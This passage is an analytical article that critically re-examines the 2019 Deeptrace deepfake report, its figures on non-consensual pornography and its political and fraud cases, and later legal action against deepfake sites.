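South Koreans made up 11% of the people shown, but uploaders put about 18% of all the videos in the "Korean" category. Security Hero's figure for the same year was 53%, according to Öhman. The differences between these figures and Deeptrace's 25% reflect which sites each team searched, and whether it counted people or videos, more than any change since 2019.

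The clearest difference concerns people who were not famous. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities with a large following, such as 100,000 on Instagram or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people (14%) fell far short of this, including 29 for whom they could find no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few or no followers. A Wikidata lookup could easily have missed such people.

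The true share of little-known people may have been higher, since Han and colleagues did not investigate the half of the names that appeared least often. It may also have been lower, because some people could have deleted their accounts after finding videos of themselves on the site. More than 40% of all the people named appeared in only one video.

Private individuals are much more common in requests for deepfakes than in the deepfakes people display. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan's board for adult requests and classed 86% as requests for fake sexual images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Even on MrDeepFakes, one buyer ordered a video of someone he described as his partner and later thanked the seller for it. Ajder and colleagues wrote that deepfake pornography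 had already harmed private individuals, but their method almost certainly undercounted them. The 99% figure describes the celebrity videos on public sites and does not show that other women are safe.

### Growth "unless decisive action is taken"

Patrini predicted in the foreword that the market for sites hosting deepfake pornography would keep growing "unless decisive action is taken". He did not define decisive action, so the prediction is hard to refute. Growth continued for years while lawmakers acted piecemeal. By 2023, 48 US states had some kind of law against sharing intimate images without consent, and New York had specifically criminalised sexual deepfakes. Yet public requests for videos on MrDeepFakes more than tripled after 2021.

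The first federal law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House of Representatives on 28 April 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it in May. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, it is a crime to publish a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable adult if the person has not consented, the content is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intends or causes harm. The penalty is up to two years in prison, and platforms covered by the Act must remove images within 48 hours of a complaint.

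MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote. According to a notice on its homepage, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the site closed because it had permanently lost "a critical service provider" and data, and it would not relaunch. The provider may have been reacting to the Act, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro stressed that nobody had confirmed a link. Journalists from Canada's public broadcaster, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat had also been investigating the site.

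The closure of MrDeepFakes removed a large collection of deepfake pornography, but not most of the supply. If the site was among the 35 in the 2023 count that WIRED reported, it held about 18% of their videos.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether activity fell elsewhere. They tracked weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed pornography forums from November 2024 to September 2025, and treated the House vote and the closure as one event. To estimate what would have happened without it, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forum. If Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section in a given week, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections, the estimated effect is

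Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …).

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mix followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event.

Activity rose on all three sites. The deepfake section of the first forum had on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more newly active contributors. The request board on 4chan had 3,294 more posts. On the second forum, the "AI-generated" category gained 103 posts a week, but the categories for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections as if the event had affected those instead. Wherever they had reported an increase, the section they were studying differed more from its prediction than any of the other sections did. For 4chan this is weak evidence, because there were only ten sections to compare.

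The researchers concluded that the event had caused the increases, but their data cannot support that conclusion. On the first forum, activity began to rise in March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and weeks before the House vote. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April. Image generators were also improving throughout the period, and a comparison with ordinary pornography cannot separate their effect from that of the law. The study is much better evidence that the activity did not collapse after the best-known site was lost and the federal law passed.

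It also ended more than eight months before June 2026, when US authorities first seized domains under the Act. They seized two after a tip from Italian police, and French police arrested the alleged operator in Nice. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos showing 14,000 people, including heads of state and legislators, according to Malwarebytes. That is nearly four times as many people as Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes. Almost all of the material was still images, which Deeptrace had not counted.

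In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced a second operation, this time under New York law, in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The 12 sites showed about 1,200 people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures. Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the case began with one woman's complaint, that prosecutors had charged nobody, and that the district attorney acknowledged many more sites were still operating.

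Courts have begun to punish individuals as well. Cole (2026) noted in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the first man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act had just received 15 years in prison. Most of that sentence probably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing child sexual abuse material. Seizing a website takes away its address, but operators who keep their files can reopen under another one, the same problem as after Reddit's ban in 2018. The Manhattan prosecutors said they would keep watching for sites that reopen.

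## The political and cybersecurity cases

Deeptrace's count provides almost no evidence about politics or crime, because the few non-pornographic videos in it were mostly harmless. Ajder and colleagues relied on nine cases for those subjects. Of these, only the Obama and Spectre videos were certainly deepfakes, and their makers said so.

| Case | Who called it fake | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
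| Gabon: president's New Year address | Political opponents | No sign of manipulation, but no certainty |
| Malaysia: sex videos | The minister's side | No sign of manipulation; poor resolution |
| Nancy Pelosi: slowed speech | Journalists | None; simple editing |
| Jim Acosta: sped-up footage | Journalists | None; simple editing |
| Barack Obama: public warning | Its makers | Certain |
| Spectre: art project | Its makers | Certain |
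| "Maisy Kinsley": false journalist | Bloomberg, her supposed employer | Visual flaws in the profile photo |
| "Katie Jones": false researcher | Outside experts | Visual flaws in the profile photo |
| UK energy firm: phone fraud | The firm's insurer | None published |

### Gabon

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and spent the following months abroad. (Ajder and colleagues date the stroke to August, which conflicts with news reports from the time.) His government released a few pictures and a silent video, and the vice-president did not acknowledge the stroke until 9 December, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). In the traditional New Year's address, which was supposed to end speculation about his health, Bongo's face looked stiff and his speech sounded unusual.

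Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, called the address a deepfake and pointed out that the eyes moved out of step with the jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the average. They also saw a motive, since the constitution requires a special election if the president is unfit to govern. But a stroke could explain the same oddities. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who believed the government was hiding the extent of the illness, still thought the man in the video was Bongo.

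On 7 January 2019, a week after the address, soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup. Their leader said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to govern, as DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reported, and the plotters called it a "pitiful sight", according to City AM's *Soldiers seize radio station in oil-rich Gabon in coup attempt* (2019). These statements suggest that the soldiers thought the video was real, because a computer-made address would not have shown how well Bongo could speak.

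Ajder and colleagues nevertheless describe the deepfake claims as part of the growing unrest before the coup. Their source, Mother Jones, published Moubamba's claim more than two months after the coup and did not say when he first made it. Doubts about the president's health clearly contributed to the coup attempt, but there is no comparable evidence that the deepfake rumour did.

Ajder and colleagues wrote that later forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation, but they did not say who did the analysis. It may have been their own, since they had given technical advice on this case and the Malaysian one. In March 2019 Deeptrace had told Mother Jones that it did not believe the video was a deepfake but could not be certain. Hany Farid thought that "something doesn't look right" but could not be certain either. Video compression added to the difficulty because it hides traces of editing,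 as Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* explained.

The coup failed within hours, and two of the soldiers died. A military court sentenced three of the plotters to 15 years in prison in 2021, and the government granted an amnesty in August 2025. Bongo returned to public life, which disproved the rumour that he was dead. He governed until the army overthrew him on 30 August 2023. In an interview three years later, which allAfrica's *Afrique Centrale* (2026) summarised, he said he had made the presidential decisions himself throughout and had never hidden his illness. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his government's silence before 9 December 2018.

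### Malaysia

In June 2019 an anonymous sender added Malaysian journalists to a WhatsApp group and sent them three grainy clips of two men in bed. A political aide, Haziq Abdul Aziz, said he was one of the men and the other was Azmin Ali, the economic affairs minister. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Azmin denied being in the video and called it a plot to end his career. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, his ally, said it was fake and that "you can produce all kinds of pictures if you are clever enough".

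Kevin Nguyen, a verification specialist at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, examined the clips for SBS News' *A gay sex tape is threatening to end the political careers*. He found no evidence of manipulation at the six points he checked, but could not rule out a very good deepfake. Patrini, Deeptrace's chief executive, told SBS News that the resolution was too low for a conclusive analysis. Ajder and colleagues cited the SBS article but left out Patrini's caveat, writing only that international experts could not find any signs of manipulation. Azmin's office still maintained that the videos were fake, according to Malay Mail's *Azmin’s office refute expert analyses, maintain viral sex videos are fake* (2019).

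Ajder and colleagues also omitted a police announcement of 18 July, made six weeks before they stopped collecting cases. The national cybersecurity agency considered it "highly probable that the video is authentic", but facial recognition could not link anyone in it to the minister, as Malaysiakini's *IGP* (2019) reported. The police also said that the leader of a political party had paid hundreds of thousands of ringgit to have the video made and distributed, according to Chew in the South China Morning Post. If that is right, there was a smear campaign, as Patrini's foreword suggests, but it used a real recording.

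In January 2020 the attorney general decided not to prosecute anyone. The cybersecurity agency, forensic experts in the United States and a private analyst had reviewed the videos and concluded that the footage was real but too poor to identify the men, according to Reuters' *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot*. Azmin said the decision vindicated him. Tahir (2020) reported in *Sex clip file still open, says IGP* that the police kept the file open in case new evidence appeared.

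These findings contradict the claim that the video was fabricated, but not Azmin's denial that he was in it. The two are easy to confuse, and a New Straits Times (2023) article about another "doctored" video still described the case as an earlier example of abuse of technology.

### The liar's dividend

Ajder and colleagues concluded from these two cases that awareness of deepfakes is enough to destabilise politics, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can cast doubt on a real recording. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018) had already used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives to people who want to dismiss an embarrassing but real recording as fake. The report describes the effect without using the term, although Citron contributed a comment on pornography to it.

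Neither case fits the term exactly. It implies that the person denying the recording is lying, and nobody has established that Azmin was in the video. He also escaped prosecution because the picture was too poor to identify anyone, not because investigators accepted that it was fake. In Gabon, Bongo gained nothing from the doubt about his video. His opponents called it fake, and some of them used the uncertainty deliberately. Adler (2019), in a Radiolab episode, followed a group who taunted Bongo from abroad with tweets and videos.

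Doubt about video played a part in both disputes. Anwar Ibrahim, Mahathir's designated successor, reportedly said that Azmin should resign if the video was authentic, and Azmin's camp took this as an attack, according to the Lowy Institute. But Anwar and Azmin were already rivals, and in Gabon the government had been secretive about the president's health for months. The evidence suggests that awareness of deepfakes made existing crises somewhat worse, but it does not support the report's stronger claim that awareness "alone" was destabilising politics.

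Patrini's foreword presents the same two cases as signs of "how deepfakes are already destabilizing political processes". The report's findings contradict this, since nobody had found a deepfake in either country. Rappler's *Porn, politics are key targets in ‘deepfakes’* repeated the quotation and described the cases as "targeting political leaders", without mentioning that experts had found no manipulation. That description doesn't fit the Gabonese case, because if the video had been a deepfake, the president's own government would have made it to protect him.

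It is possible to put a number on the liar's dividend, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes. Suppose that a voter sees a political recording that has passed a detector. Let p be the share of such recordings that the voter believed to be fake before the check, s the probability that the detector flags a fake, and f the probability that it wrongly flags a genuine recording. In the simplest case, the probability that the recording is genuine is

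(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)].

The liar's dividend is one minus this probability, or the doubt that remains about a genuine recording. If a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, the dividend is about 2% when the voter thinks that 10% of political recordings are fake. It rises to 17% when the voter thinks that half are fake, even though the recording and the detector are the same. This is the mechanism behind Deeptrace's conclusion, and it also means exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can help people who want to deny real evidence.

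Digital signatures, which a forger cannot copy, would remove the doubt about signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. If 90% of genuine recordings carried a signature, the 2% in the example would rise to 19% for an unsigned recording. That would be a problem for leaked footage, whose source often wants to stay anonymous.

### Simple edits and open satire

The clearest political deceptions in the report did not involve AI. In May 2019 somebody slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. On one Facebook page the video got more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours, and commenters called her drunk. In November 2018 the White House press secretary shared a video of CNN correspondent Jim Acosta moving his arm towards an intern who was reaching for his microphone. The video had been sped up, which made the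 movement look aggressive. The White House had revoked his press pass over the incident and restored it about two weeks later.

Ajder and colleagues called both videos shallowfakes, a term they credited to Sam Gregory. Genuine footage of both events existed, so the editing was much easier to prove than in the Gabon or Malaysia cases.

Neither of the two confirmed deepfakes was meant to deceive anyone. BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele made Obama appear to warn viewers about deepfakes. For Spectre, the art collective Brandalism matched the lips of Mark Zuckerberg, Kim Kardashian and Donald Trump to actors' voices. The three appear to describe how technologies such as mass data collection had brought them power or wealth.

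Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in the report that it was "only a matter of time" before someone tried to manipulate an election with deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues had no example of such an attempt.

### False profiles and a phone call

The cybersecurity cases begin with two fake identities. One was "Maisy Kinsley", supposedly a senior journalist at Bloomberg, which had no employee of that name. In March 2019 an account in her name connected with more than 195 people on LinkedIn. On Twitter it followed many short sellers of Tesla, investors who profit when the company's share price falls. Several of them said it had tried to obtain personal information.

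"Katie Jones" claimed on LinkedIn to be a researcher at a leading US think tank. She had only 52 connections, but they included people who worked for government officials. Experts believed the account was part of a foreign spying operation.

In both cases, the evidence for AI was that the profile photos had flaws typical of computer-generated faces. This is reasonable evidence for 2019, when such flaws were common, but it is weaker than the evidence that the identities were false. A generated face is more useful than a stolen photo because an image search cannot find the original owner. The photos do not fit the usual definition of a deepfake, since they showed no real person. Ajder and colleagues did not report that either account had obtained any secrets.

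The fraud case has the weakest evidence. Euler Hermes, a French insurer, said that in March 2019 criminals called the head of a British energy firm and imitated the voice of the chief executive of its German parent company. The insurer did not name the firm. The British executive recognised the accent and manner of speaking and sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The criminals moved the money to other accounts, and the insurer covered the loss.

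Nobody released a recording, and at the time of the report nobody had identified the criminals. The caller may have used software, but could also have been a skilled human impersonator. Both the victim and the insurer had reasons to favour the software explanation, because it made the executive's mistake easier to forgive and helped advertise fraud insurance. Voice cloning was already sold by the word, but those services turned scripts into speech and did not provide a voice that could answer questions on the telephone.

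Ajder and colleagues acknowledged that there was no concrete evidence of synthetic audio and wrote that such cases illustrate how criminals "could" use it. In their conclusions, they wrote without this caution that deepfakes "are providing" criminals with sophisticated new capabilities. The two profiles give some support to this claim for social engineering, but the energy firm's loss is not good evidence for it in the case of fraud.

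### Fraud and politics since 2019

Deeptrace's warning about fraud has since proved right in general. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, although systematic data remain limited. But these later crimes cannot establish what happened in the March 2019 phone call.

Deceptive political deepfakes now reach large audiences. In June 2025, a video more than 25 minutes long appeared to show Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, criticising the way Western media portray Africa. One version had 626,000 likes on Facebook. Full Fact, with help from a team at Witness, concluded in *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* that the video was almost certainly AI-generated. The same year, an AI-generated video falsely reported a coup in France and was still online three days after President Emmanuel Macron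 learned of the video.

Neither video was an attempt to manipulate an election, so they support Deeptrace's broader warning about politics more than Scharre's prediction. The number of likes does not measure how many people believed the Traoré video or changed their minds because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but this does not show that it changes election results.

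*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of Sudan, gives a better idea of how people react to a political fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an audio recording in which Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. The study found that only 10.3% of the comments on the post mentioned the use of AI. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it did not fit their political views. Some believed the recording but rejected the presenter's interpretation of it.

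People who reply to a political post are probably more partisan than the rest of its audience, so the result may not hold for everyone who heard the recording. It still casts doubt on the calculation of the liar's dividend, which assumes that voters consider how common fakes are and how well detectors work. If many people decide by political loyalty, better detectors will change fewer minds than the calculation predicts, and a politician who calls a real recording fake will mostly convince people who already wanted to believe it was fake.
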